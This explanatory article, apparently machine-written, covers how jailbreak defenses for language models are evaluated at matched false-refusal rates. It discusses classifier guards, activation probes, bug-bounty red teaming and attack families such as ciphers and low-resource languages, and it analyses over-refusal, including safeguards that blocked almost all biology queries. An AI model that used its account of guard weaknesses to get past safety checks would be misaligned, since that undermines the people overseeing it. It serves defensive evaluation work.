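# Comparing language model jailbreak defenses at matched false-refusal rates

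## What does it mean to compare defenses at the same false-refusal rate?

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that obtains the harmful help anyway. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the process formally in their survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). The attacker takes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and turns it into a different prompt. The model answers that prompt, and a judge decides whether the answer fulfils the original request. The judge uses the original because the new prompt may no longer resemble it.

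A jailbreak defense makes jailbreak prompts less likely to work. It can also cause a model to refuse harmless requests, such as a chemistry student's question about why a reaction is dangerous. Most defenses have a setting that makes them stricter, and stricter settings stop more attacks but also refuse more harmless requests. A low rate of successful attacks is therefore weak evidence on its own that a defense is good, since a system that refuses everything has the lowest rate. Comparing two defenses at the same false-refusal rate means adjusting them until they refuse the same share of harmless requests, then measuring which one stops more attacks.

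### The main kinds of defense

Xu and colleagues sort defenses by when they act. Safety training changes the model's parameters so that it resists harmful instructions on its own. A system prompt, the text an operator places before the conversation, can include safety instructions that guide the model's answers. Input filters screen the user's prompt before it reaches the model, and output filters check the response before it reaches the user. Some defenses also act during generation, by monitoring the model's internal state or changing how it chooses the next word.

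Many of these defenses are guards, which are classifiers that score a prompt or an exchange and flag it if the score is high enough. A guard may be a separate language model or an activation probe, a small classifier whose inputs are the numbers the main model computes internally as it processes text. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of those numbers and converts it into a probability of harm. It adds almost no computation, because the main model has already computed the numbers. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on only 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts.

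Deployed systems use several of these defenses together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage. That stage combines the scores of a probe and a separate classifier. The model itself has also had safety training, which complicates the measurements discussed later.

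### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A guard assigns each input x a score s(x), with higher scores for inputs that look more like attacks. The operator picks a threshold τ, and the guard flags x when s(x) > τ. The guard can flag a harmless input (a false positive) or fail to flag an attack (a miss). Lowering τ reduces misses but adds false positives. Reducing both requires a guard whose scores better separate attacks from harmless inputs.

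The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the guard flags. The true-positive rate (TPR), or detection rate, is the share of attack inputs that it flags. Other fields use other names for these rates. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, list "hit rate", "recall" and "sensitivity" among the synonyms for TPR, and "false alarm rate" and "fall-out" among those for FPR.

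Each threshold gives the guard one pair of error rates, its operating point. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR across all thresholds. A good guard's curve rises steeply towards the upper left corner, where a guard would catch every attack and flag no benign inputs. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input. A guard that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect guard has 1.

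Gneiting and Vogel point out that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the curve unchanged, so raw thresholds have no common meaning. Setting two guards to a threshold of 0.5 does not make them equally strict, even if both produce scores between 0 and 1. The only way to find out how strict each one is at that threshold is to run it on benign inputs.

### A worked example

Suppose a guard's scores are normally distributed on both benign prompts and attacks, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean score is 0 for benign prompts and 3 for attacks. To flag 1% of benign prompts, the operator sets the threshold at 2.33. This threshold is 0.67 below the average attack score, so the guard flags 75% of attacks.

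The general formulas come from what statisticians call the binormal model, which Gneiting and Vogel set out. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, so that Φ(z) is the probability of a value at or below z. For this guard,

TPR = Φ(3 + Φ⁻¹(FPR)) and AUROC = Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.983.

| FPR | Threshold | TPR | Benign prompts flagged, per 10,000 | Attacks missed, per 1,000 |
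|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 91% | 500 | 88 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 75% | 100 | 250 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% | 10 | 536 |

One guard has an AUROC of 0.983, which counts as "very strong" on the verbal scale that Gneiting and Vogel propose. But it misses more than half of all attacks when the operator allows only one false alarm per thousand benign prompts, which is one reason to be careful with AUROC as a summary.

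A weaker guard, whose attack scores average 2 instead of 3, would catch 64% of attacks at an FPR of 5%. If its developers published that figure and the stronger guard's developers published their 46% at an FPR of 0.1%, the weaker guard would look better by 18 points. At equal FPRs, the stronger guard catches more attacks: 91% versus 64% at an FPR of 5%, 75% versus 37% at 1%, and 46% versus 14% at 0.1%.

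A detection rate should therefore be reported with its FPR, as some developers now do. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each of its conversations for safety right after responding. At a 1% FPR, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marks as potentially harmful. That classifier supplies the labels, so the 78% measures agreement with it.

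### From the guard to the whole system

FPR and TPR measure a guard on its own. Users and attackers interact with the whole system, which includes a model that can also refuse requests, so two further rates measure what happens to their requests.

| | Benign requests | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | False-positive rate (FPR): share that the guard flags | True-positive rate (TPR): share that the guard flags |
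| Whole system | False-refusal rate: share that the guard or the model refuses | Attack success rate (ASR): share that a judge finds to have obtained harmful help |

The gap between FPR and the false-refusal rate can be large. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and counted a false refusal whenever a benign prompt failed to get an answer, whatever the cause. The benign set was 100 prompts written as harmless counterparts to harmful ones. With no safeguard, the model refused 8% of them. Two of the filters blocked none of these prompts, an FPR of zero, but the system still refused 8%. A system prompt that encouraged refusal, which has no score and cannot flag anything, raised the rate to 39%.

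If a guard only blocks requests and does not alter what the model reads, the combined refusal rate is at least the larger of the two individual rates and at most their sum. Suppose the guard flags 1% of benign requests and the model alone would refuse 8%. The system then refuses 8% if the model would have refused every flagged request anyway, and 9% if there is no overlap. These limits don't hold for components that change the prompt or the generation. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their seven safeguards one at a time, 60 of the 100 benign prompts were refused by at least one. The seven combined refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

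A flag rate can also overstate the refusal rate, because a flag need not lead to a refusal. In an intermediate version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage flagged about 10% of traffic and passed it to the second stage. They had set the second stage's threshold so that, on its own, it would flag only 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Treating the first stage's flag rate as a refusal rate would overstate refusals by a factor of about a hundred.

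Published papers use these terms inconsistently, so a reader has to check what each paper measures. *DoubtProbe* (2026) uses "false positive rate" for the share of benign prompts whose final output a judge labels a refusal, which is a false-refusal rate in the sense above. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the predecessor of Anthropic's newer system, instead reports an increase of 0.38% in the refusal rate on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, which excludes whatever the model was already refusing.

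### Why detection is not the complement of attack success

It is tempting to assume that a guard with a TPR of 75% leaves an ASR of 25%. For a guard on the input, the two rates are related by

ASR = (1 − TPR) × (share of unflagged attacks that obtain harmful help).

The last factor is usually well below one, since an attack that passes the guard must still get past the model. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in another survey with the short title *SoK*, count a jailbreak as successful only if the guard allows the exchange and the response is harmful. They measured both parts for 13 guard configurations around Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, under nine attacks. With Llama Guard on the input, about 70% of attacks passed the guard on average, but only 23% succeeded.

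That 23% is a small improvement, because the model's average ASR with no guard was 24%. Llama Guard flagged about 30% of the attacks but lowered ASR by only one percentage point, so most of the attacks it flagged must have been ones that would have failed anyway. Another guard, Prompt Guard, let through every one of a set of harmful requests in Bengali, and their ASR was 4.4%, the same as without a guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar pattern with untransformed harmful requests. An activation probe blocked 89% of them, and ASR fell from 7% to 3%.

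"Detection" means something different for guards on the output. Wang and colleagues count a miss for these guards only when they overlook harmful content in a response, and the miss rate equals the ASR for all three guards they ran in an output version.

Measuring ASR, unlike TPR, requires someone to decide what counts as harmful help. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored attacks in low-resource languages with two judges. The mean ASR was 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with a language model following a scoring rubric. They also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts could reverse the ranking of two attacks. A matched comparison therefore needs the same judge and the same number of attempts for every defense, as well as the same false-refusal rate. Tehabsim and colleagues found in a manual audit that the labels from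 two standard judging methods did not reliably track actionable harm, so they reported TPR and interpreted it only as attack prompts detected. That is a defensible way to compare guards, but it does not measure how much harm each guard prevents.

### The matching procedure

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed the idea of capping one error and then minimising the other for hypothesis tests in 1933. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, contrast it with the usual machine learning aim of minimising the total number of errors. That total weights each kind of error by how common its class is, which may have little to do with how much the user cares about it. The Neyman-Pearson approach also works when nobody knows how common attacks are, which suits jailbreaks because the share of attacks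 in the traffic depends on the attackers.

Neyman and Pearson also proved that the best rule under such a cap is to flag an input when the ratio of its probability density under attack to its density under benign use exceeds a cutoff. In the worked example, that ratio is exp(3s − 4.5) for a score s. It rises with s, so no rule based on the score alone does better than a plain threshold.

Applied to jailbreak defenses, the procedure has four steps. The formulas for the second and third follow Tehabsim and colleagues.

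1. Fix the false-refusal budget α, the highest false-positive or false-refusal rate allowed, before looking at any attack results. Tehabsim and colleagues used 5%, for comparison with earlier work, and 1% as a stricter setting closer to deployment.
2. Set each defense's threshold on benign data. For a guard, this means scoring a set of benign prompts and placing τ at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores. With 1,000 prompts and a budget of 1%, the ten highest-scoring prompts end up above the threshold. This is threshold calibration, and it is separate from probability calibration, which makes scores match real frequencies.
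3. Check the realised FPR, the share that the guard flags in fresh benign data that played no part in setting the threshold. The check matters because a threshold that meets the budget on one sample exceeds it on the wider population about half the time, as Tong and colleagues found in simulations, and because the fresh data may come from a different kind of user.
4. Run the attacks with the thresholds held where they are, and compare TPR or ASR. It helps to do this separately for each attack family, a group of attack prompts made by the same method, since an average can hide a family that the guard barely detects.

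Cunningham and colleagues compared two generations of guard by first setting both thresholds to give a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, then counting the serious vulnerabilities that human testers found per thousand queries.

The rate that the budget should cap depends on what is being compared. If two guards protect the same model and every flag leads to a refusal, matching their FPRs nearly matches their false-refusal rates. The false-refusal rates may still differ because one guard's flags may overlap more with the model's own refusals. A comparison between a guard and a system prompt, or between systems built on different models, has to use the false-refusal rate of the whole system. That rate includes the model's own refusals, so if the model refuses 8% of harmless requests unaided, no threshold can bring the system down to 1%. The budget then has to be higher or apply only to the refusals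 that the defense adds.

Some defenses cannot be adjusted to a common false-refusal rate, for instance because they have no threshold to move. One of them still ranks above another if it refuses fewer harmless requests and lets fewer attacks succeed. A setting is Pareto-optimal when no other tested setting is at least as good on both false-refusal rate and attack success rate and better on one of them. Choosing between two Pareto-optimal settings with different false-refusal rates requires a judgment about how many refused harmless requests are acceptable to prevent one attack.

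## How can a single pair of published figures mislead?

A low attack success rate may come from a better classifier or only from a threshold set to flag more prompts. Suppose we add a third guard to the worked example. Its attack scores average 1, against 3 for the strong guard, so its scores for attacks and harmless prompts overlap heavily and its AUROC is only 0.76. If its operator accepts an FPR of 44%, the threshold drops to 0.15 and the guard flags 80% of attacks. The strong guard flags 81% at a threshold of 2.11, with an FPR of 1.74%. A reader who sees only the detection rates would call the two guards about equal, but at the strong guard's FPR, the third guard would flag only 13% of attacks.

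Publishing both error rates helps, but two published pairs still support fewer conclusions than readers tend to draw from them.

### What two operating points allow one to infer

Suppose researchers test two defenses with the same model, prompts and judge. Defense A refuses 2% of harmless requests and has an attack success rate (ASR) of 5%. Defense B refuses 4% and has an ASR of 9%. A is better on both measures, so it ranks above B at these settings.

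The ranking also holds for every budget between 2% and 4%. With a budget of 3%, A already qualifies with an ASR of 5%. B refuses too much and has to raise its threshold, which can only let more of the same attacks through, so its ASR will be 9% or higher. The two published figures don't determine the ranking outside that range. A's ASR might rise quickly below 2%, or B's might fall quickly above 4%, and rankings of real detectors sometimes reverse as the budget changes.

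When one defense detects more attacks and the other flags fewer harmless prompts, their published figures do not show which is better. The strong guard in the worked example flags 46% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1%. Suppose a rival's developers publish its detection rate at an FPR of 5%. If they report 64%, the rival could be the weaker guard from the same example. If they report 91%, it could be the strong guard with a lower threshold. If they report 97%, it could be a better guard, one whose attack scores average 3.5. A reader who does not know the shape of the curves cannot tell from the reported figure whether the rival is weaker, equal or better. To rank the two, someone has to move one of the thresholds so that the FPRs match, then measure again.

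### Three systems in one paper

The FPRs of 44% and 1.74% in the opening example come from Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier screens the input, and another scores the output as the model writes it and can stop the response partway. The paper covers three systems built this way, with very different refusal rates.

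The earliest system was a prototype meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a domain. They invited 405 people to a bug-bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and about 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get answers to ten set questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report. From usage logs, the researchers estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The often-quoted "over 3,000 hours" comes from this estimate.

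None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, though nine answered more than six questions at that level. When the researchers required full detail, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports.

This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers had chosen its design and thresholds for robustness, and they list its "impractically high refusal rates" among the study's limitations. The red teaming (testing by people who play the attacker) is good evidence about the prototype at those thresholds, but it doesn't measure how well the same prototype would have resisted attacks at thresholds that ordinary users could tolerate.

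The researchers then built an improved version under the same constitution. They used a smaller model for the classifiers, described many more kinds of harmless content in the training data, and recalibrated the thresholds. This version refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. To compare it with the prototype, they reran a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty program. Claude with its ordinary safety training and no classifiers had an ASR of about 14% on these prompts. The prototype had an ASR of 0.5%, and the improved version's was lower, although an appendix describes the two as equally robust.

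On those prompts, the improved version did at least as well against attacks while refusing about a twenty-fifth as much traffic. Loosening the threshold on the old classifiers could not have produced that result, because a looser threshold never stops more attacks. The result is therefore evidence that the classifiers themselves are better, and it is a fairer basis for praise than the 3,000 hours.

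It is also weaker evidence of robustness than the bounty program itself, because the participants had written their prompts against the prototype. Someone attacking the improved version would see what it blocked and adjust. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that "these results may not be fully representative" because red teamers did not specifically target the improved system. The sample was also an easy test, since even a model with no safety training gave harmful help on only about 16% of the prompts, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the guard.

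The 0.38% figure comes from a separate version that blocks only chemical-weapons content and guards a newer Claude model. The researchers chose its thresholds by testing many combinations. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 Claude.ai conversations tested. The researchers measured this version's robustness with automated attacks, including techniques they had kept out of the training data. On these attacks, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to under 5%.

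| System | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | Evidence of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, all four weapon types | About 44% refused | No universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 or more hours of human red teaming; ASR of 0.5% on a sample of those prompts |
| Improved version, same constitution | About 1.74% refused | Same or lower ASR on the same sample; red teamers did not target it |
| Chemical-weapons version | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | ASR under 5% on automated attacks; red teamers did not target it |

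The abstract attributes the 3,000 hours to an "early" system and the 0.38% refusal figure to "enhanced" classifiers. A reader who remembers only the two numbers will credit Anthropic with a system that withstood thousands of hours of human attack while raising the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, but none of the three systems did both.

Comparisons between rows of the table can also easily mislead. The automated attacks, with an ASR just under 5%, were much harder to resist than the replayed prompts, with an ASR of 0.5%. Without classifiers, 86% of the automated attacks succeeded, compared with 14% of the replayed prompts, so the tenfold difference in ASR does not mean that one defense is ten times worse. The refusal figures also measure slightly different things, since the 0.38 points are only an increase, measured on general traffic. On chemistry-related conversations from WildChat,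 the same classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the model refused itself.

### Single-number summaries

Many evaluators combine the two rates into one score. Write B for the share of attacks that a system blocks and C for the share of harmless requests that it answers. If a fraction π of the test prompts are attacks, then

accuracy = πB + (1 − π)C.

F1, another common summary, is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the attacks blocked, FP the harmless requests refused and FN the attacks missed. HiveTrace, which runs a leaderboard for guards, uses the harmonic mean 2BC/(B + C), calculated from the guard's own error rates. Others choose a weight w and use the weighted mean wB + (1 − w)C.

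Each of these formulas gives the same score to systems that behave very differently. Suppose a lenient system refuses 2% of harmless requests and lets 20% of attacks through, while a strict system lets through only 2% of attacks. The table lists how many harmless requests the strict system could refuse and still tie with the lenient one.

| Score | Shared score | Strict system's false-refusal rate at the tie |
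|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one attack per nine harmless requests | 96.2% | 4% |
| Accuracy, equal numbers | 89.0% | 20% |
| Harmonic mean of B and C | 88.1% | 20% |
| F1, equal numbers | 87.9% | 25% |
| Weighted mean, B counting twice as much as C | 86.0% | 38% |

Both systems in the last row score 86, so a buyer cannot tell from the score whether a system will refuse one in fifty harmless requests or more than one in three.

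The relative weight of the two errors in accuracy and F1 depends on the proportion of attacks in the test set. The two systems that tie on F1 in the table would score 42% and 7% if there were a hundred harmless requests for every attack. A test set may also contain no harmless requests at all. Wu, Wang and Liao (2025), in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, define a "defense efficacy rate" with the same formula as accuracy, so it counts both blocked attacks and answered harmless prompts. In their preliminary experiment, their system blocks 98.05% of attacks, against 19.96% for GPT-4o's native defenses. Because the dataset has no safe inputs, as they note, a program that refused every prompt would have scored 100%.

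A composite score such as accuracy can also rank two guards in the wrong order. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, the strong guard in the worked example has an accuracy of 73% at an FPR of 0.1%, and the weaker guard has 79% at an FPR of 5%. The strong guard catches more attacks at any given FPR, but its operator has chosen a threshold at which its accuracy is low. One remedy is to compare each guard at the threshold that maximises its accuracy. The strong guard then scores 93% and the weaker guard 84%. But those thresholds give FPRs of 6.7% and 15.9%, so the comparison doesn't help an operator who can accept an FPR of at most 1%.

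### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The most prominent recent composite, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, takes the weighted approach. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched it on December 1, 2026, in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The Index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives more weight to the first. It draws on four public evaluations and one of the company's own, which applies common adversarial techniques. The harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones.

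Artificial Analysis says it gives refusals extra weight because this version of the Index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The two-to-one weight in the table above is an assumption for illustration. With that weight, a model that refuses everything would score 67 points, one more than a model that answers 98% of harmless requests and refuses half of the harmful ones. A harmonic mean would give the model that refuses everything a zero.

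There is a good case for publishing such a score. A company choosing a model has to weigh harmful answers against unnecessary refusals, with or without a formula. Readers can dispute a published weight, and a buyer who disagrees with it can recalculate the score if the two rates are available. Given two rates and no weight, a hurried buyer may rank models by whichever column comes first. The Index also covers only harms with no legitimate use, which makes a preference for refusal easier to defend than it would be for, say, medical questions.

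A combined score does not measure how well a defense separates attacks from harmless requests. Models also seem to differ in strictness as a separate trait. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, using a statistical method that infers hidden traits from answers to individual test items. Three factors explained most of the variation between models, including one for "refusal strictness". A difference in combined scores may therefore partly reflect how readily the two models refuse.

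The Safety Index also tests proprietary and open-weight models under different conditions. Artificial Analysis evaluates proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to estimate what a motivated attacker could get from each model, but it means that only proprietary models' scores can include the effect of safety classifiers.

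### One point per defense

Research papers often plot both rates, with a single point for each defense. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) is a typical example. Its defense, also called TERM, monitors how widely the model spreads its attention as it writes and weakens or reverses part of the model's internal processing in response. The paper compares TERM with seven other defenses on three open models, using seven attack families and 550 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, drawn from the XSTest and OKTest benchmarks. Its plots show the share of attacks blocked on the vertical axis and the false-refusal rate on the horizontal axis, so the best position is the upper left.

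TERM blocks the most attacks and refuses the fewest harmless prompts on all three models, so by the rule for two operating points it ranks above each of the other defenses at the settings tested. On Qwen2.5-7B it leads by a wide margin on both measures. On Gemma-2-9B, TERM refused 38 of the 550 harmless prompts and AdaSteer, its closest competitor, refused 40, so their false-refusal rates happen to be nearly the same. TERM blocked 89.3% of attacks on that model and AdaSteer blocked 85.9%, but the whole difference comes from prompts written in cipher, one of seven attack families. Over the other six, TERM averages 87.5% and AdaSteer 87.7%, which a single pair of figures per defense doesn't show.

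The plot shows much less about how the other defenses rank against each other. The table below gives results for four of them on Qwen2.5-7B, with TERM for comparison. The last column is the composite score that Dang and colleagues use, the share of attacks blocked minus the false-refusal rate. It ranks systems in the same order as accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts.

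| Defense | False-refusal rate | Attacks blocked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE | 3.0% | 45.0% | 42.0 |
| InferAligner | 6.6% | 65.9% | 59.3 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 6.8% | 69.6% | 62.7 |
| AdaSteer | 8.9% | 91.7% | 82.8 |
| TERM | 0.6% | 98.4% | 97.8 |

From ROSE down to AdaSteer, each defense blocks more attacks than the one above it and refuses more harmless requests. A single defense would show the same pattern if its operator made it stricter in steps. AdaSteer's block rate is 22 points higher than Jailbreak Antidote's, while its false-refusal rate is only 2 points higher, which suggests that strictness is not the whole explanation. But checking this would require a result for Jailbreak Antidote at a false-refusal rate of 8.9%, and the plot doesn't include one. Dang and colleagues describe their evaluation settings as matched because they used the same prompts, decoding settings,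 response lengths and judge for every defense, but they did not match the false-refusal rates.

Their own tests of TERM on Llama-3.1-8B show how far a defense can move across such a plot. TERM modifies the model's processing of only the most recent tokens (words or parts of words). Widening that window from 8 tokens to 128 raised the false-refusal rate on XSTest from 1.2% to 15.6%, while the share of attacks blocked barely changed, from 99% to 98%. Removing TERM's running memory of earlier signals raised the false-refusal rate from 1.4% to 83.4% and lowered the share of attacks blocked from 97% to 94%. Each of the other defenses appears in the plot at only one setting, and a different setting could have put it somewhere else.

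The composite score can also rise when the plot gives no basis for ranking the two configurations. On Qwen3-14B, adding TERM raised the share of attacks blocked from 72.7% to 79.1%, the false-refusal rate from 2.9% to 7.4%, and the composite score by 1.9 points. Discussing a similar result on another model, Dang and colleagues note that a higher score need not mean both rates improved. An operator who can accept at most 5% false refusals could run Qwen3-14B without TERM, but not with TERM at that setting.

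## How large a false-refusal budget should be allowed?

Research papers often compare guards at an FPR of 5% or 1%. Tehabsim and colleagues used both, while Cunningham and colleagues, who were building a system for deployment, set their thresholds to give 0.1%. Papers use higher rates partly because a low FPR is hard to set reliably with few benign prompts. With 1,000 benign prompts, a 5% budget leaves 50 above the threshold, but a 0.1% budget leaves one, which is too few to place the threshold reliably. Test sets also contain a much higher share of attacks than ordinary traffic. On 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts, the strong guard in the worked example flags 750 attacks and 10 benign prompts at an FPR of 1%, a ratio few people would object to.

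### When attacks are rare

Suppose the same guard screens a million requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| FPR | Harmless requests flagged | Attacks caught | Harmless requests flagged per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 91 | 550 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 75 | 130 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 46 | 22 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 39 | 13 |

At an FPR of 1%, fewer than one flagged request in a hundred is an attack. Lowering the FPR to 0.05% avoids flagging about 9,500 harmless requests, but the guard then catches 36 fewer attacks. If the threshold were raised until half of the flags were correct, the guard would catch only about 11 of the 100 attacks.

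Operators of large services want small budgets for this reason, but how small depends on how bad a missed attack is compared with a false refusal.

### The expected-cost rule

Raising the false-refusal budget from 0.05% to 1% adds about 260 false refusals for each extra attack caught. An operator choosing between those two settings should choose 1% if stopping one more attack matters more than avoiding about 260 false refusals.

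The expected-cost rule extends this reasoning to the whole ROC curve. Write π for the share of requests that are attacks, M for the cost of a missed attack and F for the cost of a false refusal. The expected cost per request is

π × M × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × F × FPR.

Lowering the threshold a little is worthwhile as long as the gain in TPR, divided by the rise in FPR, is greater than

R = (1 − π)F / (πM).

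The slope of the ROC curve is the gain in TPR per unit of FPR. For a guard like this one, the curve is steep on the left and flattens towards the right, so the best operating point is where the slope has fallen to R. In the worked example, the slope at threshold τ is exp(3τ − 4.5), the density ratio from the Neyman-Pearson argument. Setting this equal to R gives a best threshold of τ = 1.5 + ln(R)/3. With 100 attacks per million requests, the results are as follows.

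| Cost of a missed attack, counted in false refusals | Best FPR | Harmless requests flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002% | 2 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.12% | 1,200 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 11,700 | 77 |
| 10,000 | 6.7% | 66,800 | 93 |
| 100,000 | 23% | 232,000 | 99 |

The calculation also works in reverse. An operator who sets a budget directly doesn't have to state how bad each kind of error is, but the budget still implies a ratio between them. With this guard and this share of attacks, a 1% budget implies that one missed attack is as bad as about 840 false refusals, and a 0.1% budget implies that it is as bad as about 85.

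### Why the costs are disputed

For spam or petty fraud, an operator can estimate M from experience. For misuse that is rare and catastrophic, M is the damage multiplied by the probability that one missed attack leads to it, and nobody has a record of past cases to estimate that probability from. Suppose two analysts agree that an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion and a false refusal costs $1. One thinks a missed attack has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a pandemic, which makes M $10 million. The other thinks the chance is one in ten billion, which makes M $1,000. For the same guard and traffic, the first analyst should flag 79% of harmless requests and the second 1.2%.

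Anthropic made this kind of judgment when it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, on June 9, 2026. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse could be catastrophic. It took a similar approach to cybersecurity, where its classifiers block a "safety margin" of requests that it knows are probably harmless (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). According to a later Anthropic post, the company can adjust the size of this margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In effect, Anthropic accepted a higher FPR in exchange for a higher TPR.

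The harm done by a false refusal is also disputable, because it depends on what you assume would have happened otherwise. Anthropic compared its broad biology classifier with holding the whole model back for weeks or months. On that comparison, a user whose biology question is blocked loses little, since they would not have had Fable 5 at all. A biologist is more likely to compare the refusal with a Fable 5 that answers the question, and then the loss may be days of work.

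False refusals annoy paying customers, who can leave. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who reported that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. Most of the harm from a catastrophic attack, however, would fall on people who are not customers, so a developer that counted only its own losses would tend to choose too small a budget.

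Estimating M's components separately can make the argument more concrete. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe how a developer could have red teamers measure the effort needed to evade its safeguards, then feed that estimate into a quantitative model of "uplift", the extra ability an AI system gives people who want to do harm. Unlike the simple cost rule, this approach accounts for attackers who fail and try again. People can still disagree about how many capable attackers there are and how much effort they would put in, but they can see which assumption they disagree about.

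Operators can also change π by vetting users. Suppose attacks are a hundred times rarer among vetted users, at one per million requests. If a missed attack does as much harm as 10,000 false refusals, the best FPR falls from 6.7% for the public to 0.12% for the vetted group. Anthropic already separates users in roughly this way. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Vetting can wrongly admit attackers, who then face a weaker guard, so the lower budget depends on an accurate estimate of π for vetted users.

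### Per message, per conversation or per user

A budget also needs a unit, such as false flags per message or per conversation. If a guard checks every message and wrongly flags 0.1% of them independently, the chance of at least one false flag in a 50-message conversation is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. Someone who has one such conversation every working day would see a false flag about once a month.

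Real errors are not independent. A guard that reads the whole conversation scores much of the same text again with each new message, and a person working on one subject keeps using the vocabulary that set the guard off. The same average of 0.1% per message can therefore describe very different services:

| How the errors fall | 50-message conversations with a false flag |
|---|---|
| Independently, on everyone | 4.9% |
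| On 2% of users, who have 5% of their messages flagged | 1.8% overall, but 92% for those users |
| On 0.1% of users, who have every message flagged | 0.1% overall, but 100% for those users |

By the share of conversations affected, the last service looks the best, yet it is useless to one user in a thousand.

Reports about Fable 5 suggest that its errors were concentrated in certain kinds of work. *False Positives*, an article on the news site it-daily, describes developers whose requests triggered the safeguards because their project files contained words such as "security", "hook" or "unsafe". Since "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in the programming language Rust, a Rust programmer could trigger the safeguards repeatedly while a novelist never encountered them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI found Fable 5 refused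 nearly 100% of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions.

Anthropic's headline figure at the launch used a different unit. Anthropic announced that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, although its support pages explain that the classifiers check every request. If every session had 50 requests and errors were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.1% of requests. With 10 requests per session, it would be about 0.5%, and if every request in the flagged sessions was flagged, it would be 5%. The figure also includes requests that the safeguards were right to stop, so it is an upper limit on false alarms. Comparing it with a rate of 0.1% of conversations therefore would not show that one system is fifty times stricter.

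### When a flag leads to a weaker model

F in the cost rule depends on what happens after a false flag. When Fable 5's cybersecurity or biology classifiers flag a request, an older, less capable model (at launch, Claude Opus 4.8) answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic argued that this "fallback" is a far better experience than an outright refusal. If it is a tenth as bad for the user, the best budget is the same as if missed attacks were ten times as harmful. An operator who would otherwise choose 1.2% should then choose 6.7%, provided that the weaker model gives attackers no dangerous help.

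How much the user loses from a fallback depends on the task. The two models may give nearly the same answer to someone asking what a blood test means, but someone who chose Fable 5 for difficult scientific work loses the capability they wanted. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a set of capability tests, and that most of these tasks were science questions.

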